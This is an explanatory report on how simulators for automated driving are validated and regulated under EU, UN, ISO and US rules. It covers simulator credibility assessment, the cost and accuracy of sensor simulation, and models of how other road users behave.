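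That other evidence has to support a much stronger claim. A footnote in the rules suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible limit for market entry. By the exposure formula, showing this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's research centre, stresses that the figure is only an example. The manufacturer chooses the measure and the limit, and has to justify both by comparison with similar transport services.

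The European Commission's 2026 amendment did not change the ban on simulation-only approval, the list of physical tests or the rules for checking simulators. It mainly covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The 2022 rules allowed this only in predefined parking facilities and only for cars that a human can also drive. The amendment extends it to other vehicles, caps the speed at 30 km/h and adds a set of test scenarios. In some scenarios, the tester covers a sensor, cuts the wireless connection or places a small object just beyond a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests.

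### How the credibility assessment works

Before simulated results can count, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for its intended use. The Commission's rules call this a credibility assessment. The assessment sets limits on the simulator's use. For example, a simulator might qualify only for dry roads below 60 km/h.

The assessment covers five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it
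- accuracy: how closely it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the operational design domain and the system under assessment

Evidence for these properties comes from five factors: how the simulator is managed, the team's expertise, a description of the simulator and its limits, the origin of its data, and a group covering verification, validation and uncertainty. The assessor compares the level achieved on each factor with the level required.

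How much scrutiny a tool gets depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how strongly its results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

**People and data.** Besides keeping the version records described earlier, the manufacturer must explain why it trusts both the team that validates the simulator and the team that uses it. Users who don't know a simulator's limits can draw wrong conclusions from it even if it is sound. The manufacturer also documents where its validation data came from and how it calibrated the model (adjusted its parameters to fit measurements). If the simulator uses random numbers, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

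Next, the manufacturer describes what the simulator is for, what it leaves out and where its errors might come from. It also decides how closely the simulation must match reality and explains why that is close enough for the test.

In **verification**, engineers check that the software correctly implements the intended model, whether or not the model resembles a real road. They look for coding faults, try a wide range of inputs to find unrealistic behaviour, and estimate numerical errors. For example, if a simulator updates 100 times a second, a car at 40 km/h moves 11 centimetres between updates, so the simulator can misplace a collision by about that much.

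Verification includes a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary the inputs and see how much the results change. This shows which inputs most need careful measurement.

Engineers then validate the simulator by comparing it with the real world. They might compare how often the sensors detect an object, how the car's speed changes over time or when it starts to brake. They summarise the agreement in a statistical measure and check it against the threshold chosen earlier.

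The manufacturer can validate parts of the simulator separately, such as the sensor or brake model, or validate the whole system together. The rules require only "one or more" of these approaches, so a simulator could meet the requirement if each part passes, even if the whole system would not. The authority reviews the documents and can choose to run its own physical tests of the complete simulator.

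**Uncertainty.** Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainties in the inputs, calibrated parameters and model structure, works out their combined effect on the results, and adds a safety margin where needed. It also tries to separate natural variation, which further study can't remove, from gaps in knowledge that better measurements can reduce.

### A braking test with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A manufacturer wants credit for simulated tests in which a pedestrian steps in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The metric is the stopping distance, measured from the moment the pedestrian comes into view. The simulated car takes 0.4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin braking, and travels 4.4 metres in that time. It then brakes at 7 m/s² and travels another 8.8 metres (v²/2a), so its stopping distance is a little over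 13 metres.

Before comparing anything, the manufacturer decides that the average simulated and real distances may differ by at most 0.5 metres over 20 paired runs. On the track, the real car needs 0.3 metres more than the simulated one on average, so the simulator passes.

An individual result can still be wrong by more than that. The manufacturer therefore estimates how much each source of uncertainty could change the stopping distance:

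| Source | Standard deviation | Effect on stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Input: speed when the pedestrian appears | 0.1 m/s | 0.20 m |
| Parameter: detection delay | 0.05 s | 0.56 m |
| Parameter: braking deceleration | 5% | 0.44 m |
| Structure: choice of tyre model | difference between two models | 0.30 m |

If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is

√(0.20² + 0.56² + 0.44² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.80 metres

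If the errors also follow a normal distribution, only one run in twenty will exceed the expected distance by more than 1.645 × 0.80, or about 1.3 metres. Adding the average error of 0.3 metres gives a safety margin of 1.6 metres.

The manufacturer now counts a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops at least 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian. If the car stops in time in 990 of 1,000 simulated runs, but with less than 1.6 metres to spare in 60 of them, the manufacturer can claim 930 passes. The 60 doubtful runs are the obvious ones to repeat on the track.

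The table also shows that money would be better spent on reducing the uncertainty about the detection delay than on an expensive tyre model. Halving the uncertainty about the delay would reduce the margin to about 1.3 metres, while halving the uncertainty about the tyres would only reduce it to about 1.5 metres.

The margin is valid only for conditions like those of the paired runs. If all 20 took place in daylight with a standard dummy, they provide no evidence about a child in a dark coat at dusk. If the car took twice as long to detect that child, it would travel an extra 4.4 metres before braking, nearly three times the margin.

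### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). One is a UN Regulation on vehicle approval, under an agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

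The UN Regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier estimate of about a month. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct legal effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and to notify the forum in writing if it decides that it cannot.

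Both sets of rules require a manufacturer to show that its testing methods are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that in the draft this requirement applied to track and road tests as well as to simulation. That makes sense, because a track test is also a model of real traffic, with a foam dummy in place of a pedestrian.

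The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that authorities would judge whether each test environment was suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more testing. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum, and its *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain (the linked programs that produce the simulated results).

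The UN approach may give simulation a larger role than the EU's existing rules do. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the draft UN regulation, would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, as long as the tests stay within the toolchain's capabilities. Under the 2022 EU rules, the authority must see the listed tests performed physically.

The UN rules contain few pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at a meeting in March, recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely less on strict tests than on audited safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One requirement in the draft, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall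 not cause a collision". The draft gave no numerical performance requirement to go with it.

This is partly diplomatic, since the same text has to work in countries with very different approval systems. It also has to cover cars, buses and lorries in any operational design domain. A braking test designed for a slow shuttle would be of little use for a lorry on a motorway. A safety case requires each manufacturer to identify the dangers of its own vehicle and choose tests to match.

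### The ISO standard

The international standards body ISO is preparing guidelines for qualifying the virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems. By June 2026 it had registered the final draft for formal approval, the last stage before publication. The guidelines cover open-loop and closed-loop tests, including software-in-the-loop testing, and may extend to setups with real hardware or a real vehicle.

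They do not cover validating individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics. A manufacturer would need separate evidence that its simulated lidar behaves like real lidar. This is a large exclusion, because clean simulated sensor data hid the modular system's fault in the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

### What American regulators and Waymo require

The United States has no federal rule on how a developer must test an automated driving system before using it on the road. Federal safety standards cover the vehicle, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. A company can apply to NHTSA for an exemption to sell or commercially operate a car that doesn't meet the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. Since June 2025, NHTSA has been able to attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them later, for instance to allow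 a wider operating area as the technology improves.

NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. Federal law requires such standards and their tests to be objective, so a broad duty to present a convincing safety case would fit poorly. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. American regulators may therefore end up with more fixed tests than the UN rules contain, although they now have fewer.

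California's Department of Motor Vehicles fills part of the gap by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Its 2018 rules require a company applying for deployment to describe its testing and certify that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe, but they set no standard for a simulator's accuracy. In April 2025 the department proposed also requiring a safety case and, for light vehicles, at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. By the exposure formula, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below about 60 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. Testing over that distance can reveal that a car is obviously unready, but it can't establish that the car is as safe as a human driver.

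Waymo's own methods make much heavier use of simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes how the company tests responses to emergencies that other road users cause. Waymo collects scenarios from human crashes, its own driving and expert analysis, then runs all the scored tests in simulation. Track and road driving still matter because Waymo builds many of the simulations from sensor data recorded there.

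The pass mark comes from the model of an unimpaired, attentive driver mentioned earlier, which is a tougher standard than the average human. But Waymo designed the model, chose the scenarios and built the simulator. An error in simulated braking could affect both the software and the model driver and might partly cancel out, whereas an error in simulated sensor data could inflate the software's results without changing the model driver's.

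Collision avoidance is one of several criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at the company, lists others, including predicted collision risk, cybersecurity and the handling of problems found in the field. Simulation can help predict collision risk by running the new software through large amounts of ordinary driving. Road testing shows whether the software encounters situations missing from the scenario collection. Waymo's reviewers weigh these results together, and the company makes the final decision itself.

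### Who sets the thresholds

The case for letting manufacturers choose their own thresholds is that no single number suits every test. A half-metre error in a simulation hardly matters when a car follows a lorry at a long distance, but it can determine whether the car hits a pedestrian. A single threshold would make some simulators needlessly expensive and let others pass too easily. Fixed tests also encourage developers to tune their software to pass them. Rules that prescribed particular sensors or simulation methods would soon be out of date.

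AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports rules based on what a car must achieve. But it also asked NHTSA to clarify what minimum standards apply to validating simulations, and to require public summaries of safety cases. The UN rules require the manufacturer to assemble the safety case for its own product, and AAMVA wants NHTSA to require an independent review of it as well.

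In the invented braking test, the manufacturer chose a margin that would be large enough in 95% of runs. If it had chosen 80%, the margin would have shrunk from 1.6 metres to about 1.0, and some of the 60 doubtful runs would have passed without any change to the car or the simulator. The EU rules require a justification for the agreed tolerance but don't specify a confidence level. They also forbid the authority to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own.

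An authority can reject a manufacturer's weak justification, but only if it has enough expertise to recognise one, and the manufacturer will usually know its simulator far better than the assessor does. The valet parking amendment shows that the Commission is willing to let authorities set pass marks where the setting is narrow and the speeds are low. Setting them would be harder for a robotaxi service covering a whole city.

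The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, argues that the true test will be operational experience. Monitoring after release can reveal a bad threshold, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

EU authorities could check much of this earlier, using tests they already have to witness. Before each track test, the assessor could choose the speed and the obstacle, then ask the manufacturer to submit the simulator's prediction. Comparing the prediction with the result would test the simulator on cases the manufacturer had not selected, and would require little more than a few extra simulations.

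## What realistic sensor simulation costs

In the invented braking test, the largest uncertainty was how long the car takes to detect a pedestrian. An engineer can measure that delay on a track and enter it into the simulator. Or the simulator can produce camera images and lidar readings for the car's own perception software, so that the delay becomes a result of the test. The second method costs far more, and how much more depends on where the images come from.

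There are few good figures on how much computing or money realistic sensor simulation takes. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 19 report anything about running time or computing load. No self-driving company appears to publish the full cost of a simulated mile, including salaries. Most available figures come from research papers that used different computers, so they can show a hundredfold difference in speed between two methods but not a 20% difference.

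### Object lists

The cheapest method does not simulate the sensors. The simulator tracks every road user and gives the planner a list of positions, sizes and speeds. In the van scene, the list omits the girl while the van blocks the straight line between her and the car, then gives her exact position once that line is clear.

Simulation is very fast when the computer doesn't have to draw anything. *Waymax* (2023), a simulator for driving research, ran 44,000 scenarios in under two minutes on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or about a fiftieth of a second of GPU time per scenario. *GPUDrive* (2024) reports a peak of 2.3 million steps per second, counting one step each time the simulator computes what one road user can observe.

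The driving software can use up much of that saving. *Patronus* (2026) ran CARLA on a desktop computer, disabled server-side rendering and supplied the true positions of nearby road users. But the same GPU also ran a 10-billion-parameter driving model, and the simulation advanced at only about half real-time speed.

In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) checked a simulator of this kind at Volvo Cars. They ran three scenarios five times each on a test track, then repeated them in simulation: approaching a stationary car at 70 km/h, meeting a car that cuts in, and following a car that swerves away to reveal a stationary one. The typical error in the test car's speed was below 10% in every run they analysed. The error ranged from 5% to 44% for the distance to the other car, and from 15% to 37% for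 braking and acceleration.

Most of the correlations between simulated and real signals were above 0.9, but high values are to be expected because each correlation compares two curves over a single run, and any two cars that brake from the same speed will trace similar curves. Luo and colleagues' pairing method needs a different correlation, calculated across the results of many scenarios.

Fei and colleagues also adjusted the range of the simulated sensors to match what the real car had achieved on the track. That is reasonable for testing planning and braking, which is what Volvo uses the simulator for, but it means the simulator could not have predicted when the car would detect the obstacle. Whenever the perception software changes, the range may change too, so somebody has to measure it again.

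### Game engines

A game engine simulates the car's sensors. Designers build a three-dimensional street with surface materials, and the engine calculates what a camera on the car would record. For lidar, the simulator sends out virtual pulses, finds the first surface each one hits, and calculates the distance to it and the strength of the reflection. More detailed models also weaken the pulses in bad weather and drop some of the returns, as happens with real lidar.

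Building the streets is the main expense. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025), by a team working on driverless vehicles at Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, reports that hand-made scenes have high modelling and art costs and still don't look like real sensor data. Nobody seems to publish a price per street. Researchers mostly avoid the cost by sharing scenes. In the survey, 45 of the 235 studies use CARLA, which comes with ready-made towns. A robotaxi company that wants to simulate its own streets can't rely on these shared towns.

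Simulation takes more computing time as the number and quality of the images rise. *MIDGARD* (2022), an off-road simulator, advances about 120 steps a second at high image quality, but captures only 60 frames a second from a single camera of 512 by 512 pixels. A self-driving car usually has several cameras with many more pixels each. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, testing one driving model on CARLA takes hours, and one standard benchmark there has 220 routes. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws the views of many cars at once on the GPU and lets the user reduce the resolution or the number of cameras to gain speed. These reductions suit training, where the software needs enormous amounts of practice, but are less suitable for testing whether a car can recognise a distant child.

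In a game engine, the designer decides what is behind the van, so the engine can draw the street correctly from any position, which is difficult with newer methods. If the company moves a camera on its cars, an engineer only has to change the camera's coordinates in the simulation.

### Rebuilding recorded streets

Neural rendering starts from a recorded drive instead of a designer's model. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network learns the colour and density of every point in the street. Rendering is slow because, for each pixel, the computer has to query the network at many points along a line from the camera into the scene.

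Gaussian splatting represents the street as many small, soft-edged, coloured blobs. The computer draws them from a position where the real car took a photo, compares the drawing with the photo, and adjusts the blobs' positions, sizes, colours and transparency. It repeats this thousands of times until the images match. It can then draw the street from nearby positions where the car never was. Moving vehicles get their own sets of blobs, so a tester can move or delete each vehicle.

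Zeng and colleagues rendered 46.7 camera frames a second with their splatting method and 0.2 with a NeRF. For lidar, the rates were 15.0 and 1.6. Reconstructing a recorded stretch of road took 132 minutes on one GPU, or 44 minutes on four. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, that is about $2 to $3 per scene, or less than $30,000 for 10,000 scenes. This estimate leaves out the recording car, data storage and engineers, which probably cost much more.

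Other teams report similar times. *CARLA-GS* (2026) needed about two hours on one GPU for a scene of 100 frames from three cameras, not counting the time to prepare depth maps and other inputs. *CriticalScenes* (2026) rebuilt 53 scenes in a median of 59 minutes each, then made 1,060 attempts to stage dangerous encounters in them, of which 92% were feasible. Since one rebuilt scene can be used for several encounters, the nominal processing time was only about 19.5 minutes per accepted scenario.

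A developer can also do most of the work in advance. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) trains a single network to rebuild any driving scene in one pass, instead of fitting each street separately. Training took about six days on eight computing nodes. It used about 40,000 clips of 10 to 20 seconds each, or 110 to 220 hours of driving, all with lidar data and automatically generated labels. A large fleet can collect that much driving in a day, but a start-up with two test cars would need weeks.

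Reconstruction works worst when the new software drives differently from the car that made the recording. Zeng and colleagues tested this on roads recorded from several parallel lanes. They measured pixel accuracy using PSNR, a logarithmic scale on which a drop of ten points means ten times the squared error. Their method scored 26.8 on average across 45 clips. In tests on three roads, it scored 18.1 when they moved the camera one lane sideways (3.5 metres) and 16.5 when they moved it two lanes.

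Repairing the shifted views with an image-generating model raised the scores to 20.6 and 20.2 but took more than 17 seconds per frame. Adding the repaired images to the reconstruction brought the speed back to 27 frames per second and kept most of the improvement. However, the repaired parts are the image-generating model's prediction of what the street looks like.

In the van scene, simulating a car that swerves instead of braking would require such images, but the recording never showed what was behind the van when the girl stepped out. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes reconstruction as faithful "within captured corridors" and well suited to what-if tests inside a recorded scene. A reconstruction is also quick to update, because a fleet that still drives the street collects new recordings anyway.

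### Generated streets and the Waymo World Model

A world model here is a neural network that generates the next images from the previous ones and the car's movements. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for such models, uses them in closed-loop tests that end when the car finishes the route, hits something or leaves the road.

Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, matched to the sensors on its own cars. An engineer can control the result in three ways:

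- driving actions, which can follow a recorded route or depart from it
- a scene layout, which sets the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users
- written instructions, which change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene

Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there. Waymo considers this the most realistic and factual use because it starts from real footage. But a dashcam has no lidar, so the model still has to infer the lidar data.

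Waymo gives no figures for the model's training data, computing time, price or accuracy. It says that longer scenes are harder to compute and keep stable, and that a more efficient variant brings a "dramatic reduction in compute", but it doesn't give the size of the reduction. The cost of updating the model is also unknown. Since the model's lidar output is specific to Waymo's hardware, a new lidar would presumably require new recordings and more training.

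Some developers combine generation with other methods to keep more control. The simulator in *Apollo World* (2026) moves traffic using explicit rules or models, then generates the sensor data from the resulting layout or from images of a reconstructed street. Each car's location is therefore known exactly, and the network generates only its appearance. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a system that starts from a single image and an abstract description of the scene. The paper reports more natural pedestrian movement than reconstruction achieves, which matters for a test involving a running child.

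### Checking a scene that nobody has recorded

If a world model generates a street that a real car has driven, the tester can compare the generated street with the real one. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed real images through its simulation and compared the planner's output on the real and simulated versions. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This is good agreement, but the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so evenly spread disagreements would occur about once a minute.

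A simulation can also be checked by whether it ranks versions of the software in the right order. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions in a generated world and in real vehicles. The rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are negative presumably because one scale counts successes and the other failures. With only six versions, a measured correlation of 0.88 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.99. The result is encouraging for choosing between versions, but it covers only mistakes common enough to observe in real cars.

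Neither check is possible for the elephant. Waymo's fleet has no lidar recordings of one to compare with, and the model has to extrapolate from other objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest evaluating generated scenes from new viewpoints, and checking how other road users react and whether the scenes are consistent over time and between sensors. A tester can check some of these without a real recording. If the camera image shows the elephant 20 metres away and the lidar points put it at 25, at least one of them is wrong. But the two outputs can agree and both be wrong, especially when the same network generated them.

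A developer could also hold back some unusual scenes, such as the first snowfall in a new city, and have the model generate them from a description. If the perception software makes the same mistakes on the generated snow as on the real snow, that is some reason to trust the model with other rare scenes. The held-back scenes must be absent from the training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on an enormous collection of videos. Developers can also test parts of a rare scene separately. For example, an engineer can't arrange a flood but can measure how lidar reflects from standing water in a car park.

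For scenes that none of these checks cover, a simulated failure can still be useful. If the car drives into the flooded cul-de-sac, engineers can investigate why and try to reproduce the fault some other way. A simulated success is much less useful because it can't contribute to an estimated crash rate when nobody knows how realistic the scene is or how often it occurs.

### Track time, staff and trade secrets

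Checking any method except pure invention requires real driving, and this may be the largest cost. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) describes it best. The paper reports on a workshop with seven participants from a three-year Swedish research project that compared simulated tests with track tests of a Volvo XC90, and on a later survey of ten project members. The participants named 17 problems, of which only about 30% were technical.

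Everyone at the workshop mentioned the shortage of track time. The partners sometimes had to book the track before they knew what they needed to measure. Sensors failed during the tests, and some faults only became visible afterwards, when it was too late to repeat the run. The suggested remedy was to book spare days, which costs more. Staff also left during the project, and their successors had to restart some tasks, occasionally more than once.

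Sensor suppliers were another obstacle, because an accurate model of a lidar has to include its weaknesses, which suppliers don't want to reveal. They share models that nobody else can inspect, or none at all. One participant said that resolving differences over intellectual property can take months or years. The project also lacked agreed thresholds for when a simulation is good enough, which the European approval rules leave to the manufacturer.

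This is one project's experience, and Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad give no prices. A company that designs its own sensors, as Waymo does, avoids some of the secrecy but still needs the track, the staff and the spare days.

### What the realism buys

The most direct evidence is the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues. Besides counting failures, the researchers measured how far each path strayed from the real car's path. Roughly speaking, the figures give the largest gap, in metres, between two cars that follow the two paths from start to finish:

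| System and course | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3.73 | not run | 0.40 |
| Modular, easy course | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Modular, harder course | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0.37 | not run | 0.15 |

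Separate tests measured the errors in the simulated chassis. Given identical commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Using the real chassis removed nearly all of both errors, but it didn't bring the paths on the harder course any closer to the real ones; only mixed reality did. On a scale of image similarity where 1 means identical, fully simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 and mixed ones scored 0.93. The average lidar error fell from about 11 centimetres to 4.

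Mixed reality also had errors in where virtual obstacles appeared in the image. A single virtual obstacle 120 centimetres away overlapped with the real obstacle's position by 90%. With two obstacles 160 centimetres away, towards the edges of the image, the overlap was 29%.

The scale of the experiment limits what a car company can learn from it. A Donkey Car has no realistic suspension or weight distribution, and in the throttle tests it averaged 0.61 metres per second, which is slower than walking. At that speed, braking errors hardly matter. The driving software also ran on a workstation in every test, so the experiment did not measure delays in a car's own computer. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

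Zeng and colleagues tested a much more realistic simulator with software for full-size vehicles. They took 50 recorded clips in which their vehicle followed another one or another one cut in, and measured how far the simulated vehicle drifted from the path it had really driven. As a baseline, they skipped the simulated sensors and supplied the perception results from the real drive. The table gives the median drift in metres, followed by the drift that one clip in ten exceeded:

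| Situation and direction | Real perception results | Simulated sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Following, sideways | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.43 |
| Following, along the road | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 3.33 |
| Cut-in, sideways | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.29 / 0.99 |
| Cut-in, along the road | 3.19 / 3.20 | 0.90 / 5.36 |

The car-following clips averaged 110 metres and the cut-in clips 180 metres. Zeng and colleagues consider the extra drift small enough for those distances to use simulated sensors in full tests. That seems fair for checking whether the software broadly does the right thing, but it isn't for near-collisions, because a drift of 5.36 metres is longer than most cars and the whole safety margin in the invented braking test was 1.6 metres.

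In the last row, the median drift was unexpectedly smaller with simulated sensors than with real perception results. The baseline was off by almost exactly 3.2 metres in most clips, which suggests a constant error somewhere in the simulated traffic or vehicle. The simulated sensors may have introduced an error in the opposite direction that partly cancelled it. If so, correcting only one of these errors could make the combined result worse.

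There is better evidence that realistic simulated sensor data is useful for training. Zeng and colleagues added simulated scenes with rare objects to their training data and tested the perception software on real recordings. The software detected 69% of hanging chains, up from 37%, and 31% of signboards, up from 12%. Its overall precision fell from 87.8% to 86.5%. Testing on real recordings shows whether the simulated data helped, so nobody has to prove first that the simulated scenes are accurate.

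### Lifelike images and accurate verdicts

Of the 235 studies surveyed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 (76%) propose ways to shrink the reality gap. The studies use four types of measures: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Comparisons of sensor data are the most common, appearing in 107 studies, while only 34 studies report safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies combine different types, but only nine of these cover at least three, and only three cover all four.

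Better images make a test result more accurate only if they change what the driving software does and that change affects whether the car passes. If a simulator improves its clouds, the car will probably drive exactly as before. If the car brakes 10 centimetres earlier but had five metres to spare, it passes either way. But a timing error that nobody would notice in a video can determine whether the car passes when the margin is small.

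Image scores can also change very little when a simulator gets an important part of the picture wrong. Suppose a distant child covers 20 by 50 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 camera image, or about 0.05% of it. If a simulator with a PSNR of 27 dB leaves her out, and the pixels where she should have been are off by 50 brightness levels out of 255, the score falls by about 0.04 dB. Improving the road texture could easily raise it by more than that.

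Some studies therefore run perception software on the images instead of comparing pixels. *CriticalScenes* found that two driving systems detected at least 98% of its inserted vehicles at distances of 5 to 15 metres. The vehicles are therefore recognisable, but they may be easier to recognise than real ones, and the figure leaves out vehicles that were partly or fully hidden. Those hidden cases matter most in the example of the girl behind the van. She would also have to move like a real child for realistic images of her to be useful.

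Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running matched tests in simulation and reality and reporting how often the verdicts disagree, with false confidence and false alarms counted separately. A developer could decide whether a better renderer is worth its price the same way, by running 50 track scenarios through both the old and the new simulator and counting the wrong verdicts from each. The choice of scenarios matters a lot, because if 45 of the 50 are so easy that the car passes on the track and in both simulators, the developer has paid for 50 track tests but can use only five to tell the simulators apart.

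## What realistic road-user behaviour costs

Realistic sensor rendering can show a van, a cyclist or a child, but a simulator needs another method to determine how they move. The cheapest is log replay, which repeats recorded movements, so a replayed vehicle can't react when the tested car does something that wasn't in the recording.

### Why log replay stops being valid

In an invented example, a recording shows two cars driving down a street at 10 metres per second (22 mph), 12 metres apart, and neither brakes. A developer replays the recording with new software in the front car, and the software brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian near the kerb. The front car stops after 1.7 seconds and 8.3 metres. The car behind repeats its recorded movement and hits the front car 2.0 seconds after the braking began, still doing 10 metres per second.

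A human driver would have braked too, and the result would have depended on how soon:

| Car behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Replayed from the recording | Hits the front car at 10 m/s |
| Driver who brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds | Hits it at 6 m/s |
| Driver who brakes equally hard after 1.0 second | Stops 2 metres short |

Since both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids the crash by reacting within 1.2 seconds, the time the car takes to cover the 12-metre gap at that speed.

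In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of conflict occurs when a car departs from its recorded path. They built 2,636 scenarios in which the car turns a different way, shifts sideways or changes speed. When the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded movements, 83% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The rate for ordinary driving would be much lower, because they chose scenarios where other drivers would need to react.

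Replay can also hide faults. *SimNet* (2021) describes driving software that had learned to wait for the car behind it to move before setting off. Under replay, the car behind moved at the same time as in the recording, so the software seemed to work. When a learned model controlled the car behind, that car waited for the one in front, which exposed the fault.

### Rule-based drivers

The usual replacement for replay is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to explain traffic jams on German motorways. The formula is

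dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, a its maximum acceleration, and s the gap to the car ahead. The exponent δ, often 4, controls how acceleration fades as the car nears v₀. The desired gap s\* is usually

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap when stationary, T the time gap the driver keeps, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term in the first formula is almost zero and the car speeds up towards v₀. When the real gap is much smaller than the desired one, that term dominates and the car brakes.

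In the example, the car behind could follow this model with a = b = 1.5 m/s², T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m and v₀ = 15 m/s. It would then start slowing as soon as the front car does, never brake harder than about 4.5 m/s², and stop about 2 metres behind it.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) takes almost no compute to run and needs no training data, but its drivers react instantly and are never distracted. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes such drivers as overly accommodating, while drivers replayed from recordings seem far too aggressive because they never give way. A tested car that pushes into a small gap may therefore crash under replay but not in IDM traffic.

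IDM also covers only speeding up and slowing down. In nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planning software, IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane, so they can't steer around an obstacle. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded movements because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, their behaviour is often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

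### Drivers learned from recordings

A learned model imitates recorded road users. SMART, which many later systems build on, works somewhat like a language model. It divides movement into half-second pieces and learns to predict each road user's next piece from the map and everyone's recent movements. During a simulation, it draws one of the likely pieces for each road user, moves them all accordingly, and repeats the process. The car behind can now brake, swerve or react late, as long as the recordings contain enough similar situations.

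Recordings often leave out the reason for what a driver did. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle the recording car can't see. The data then show a car stopping for no apparent reason, and a model trained on them may produce unexplained stops too. Wang and colleagues added a second network that rates possible movements using information about the whole scene, which reduced collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%.

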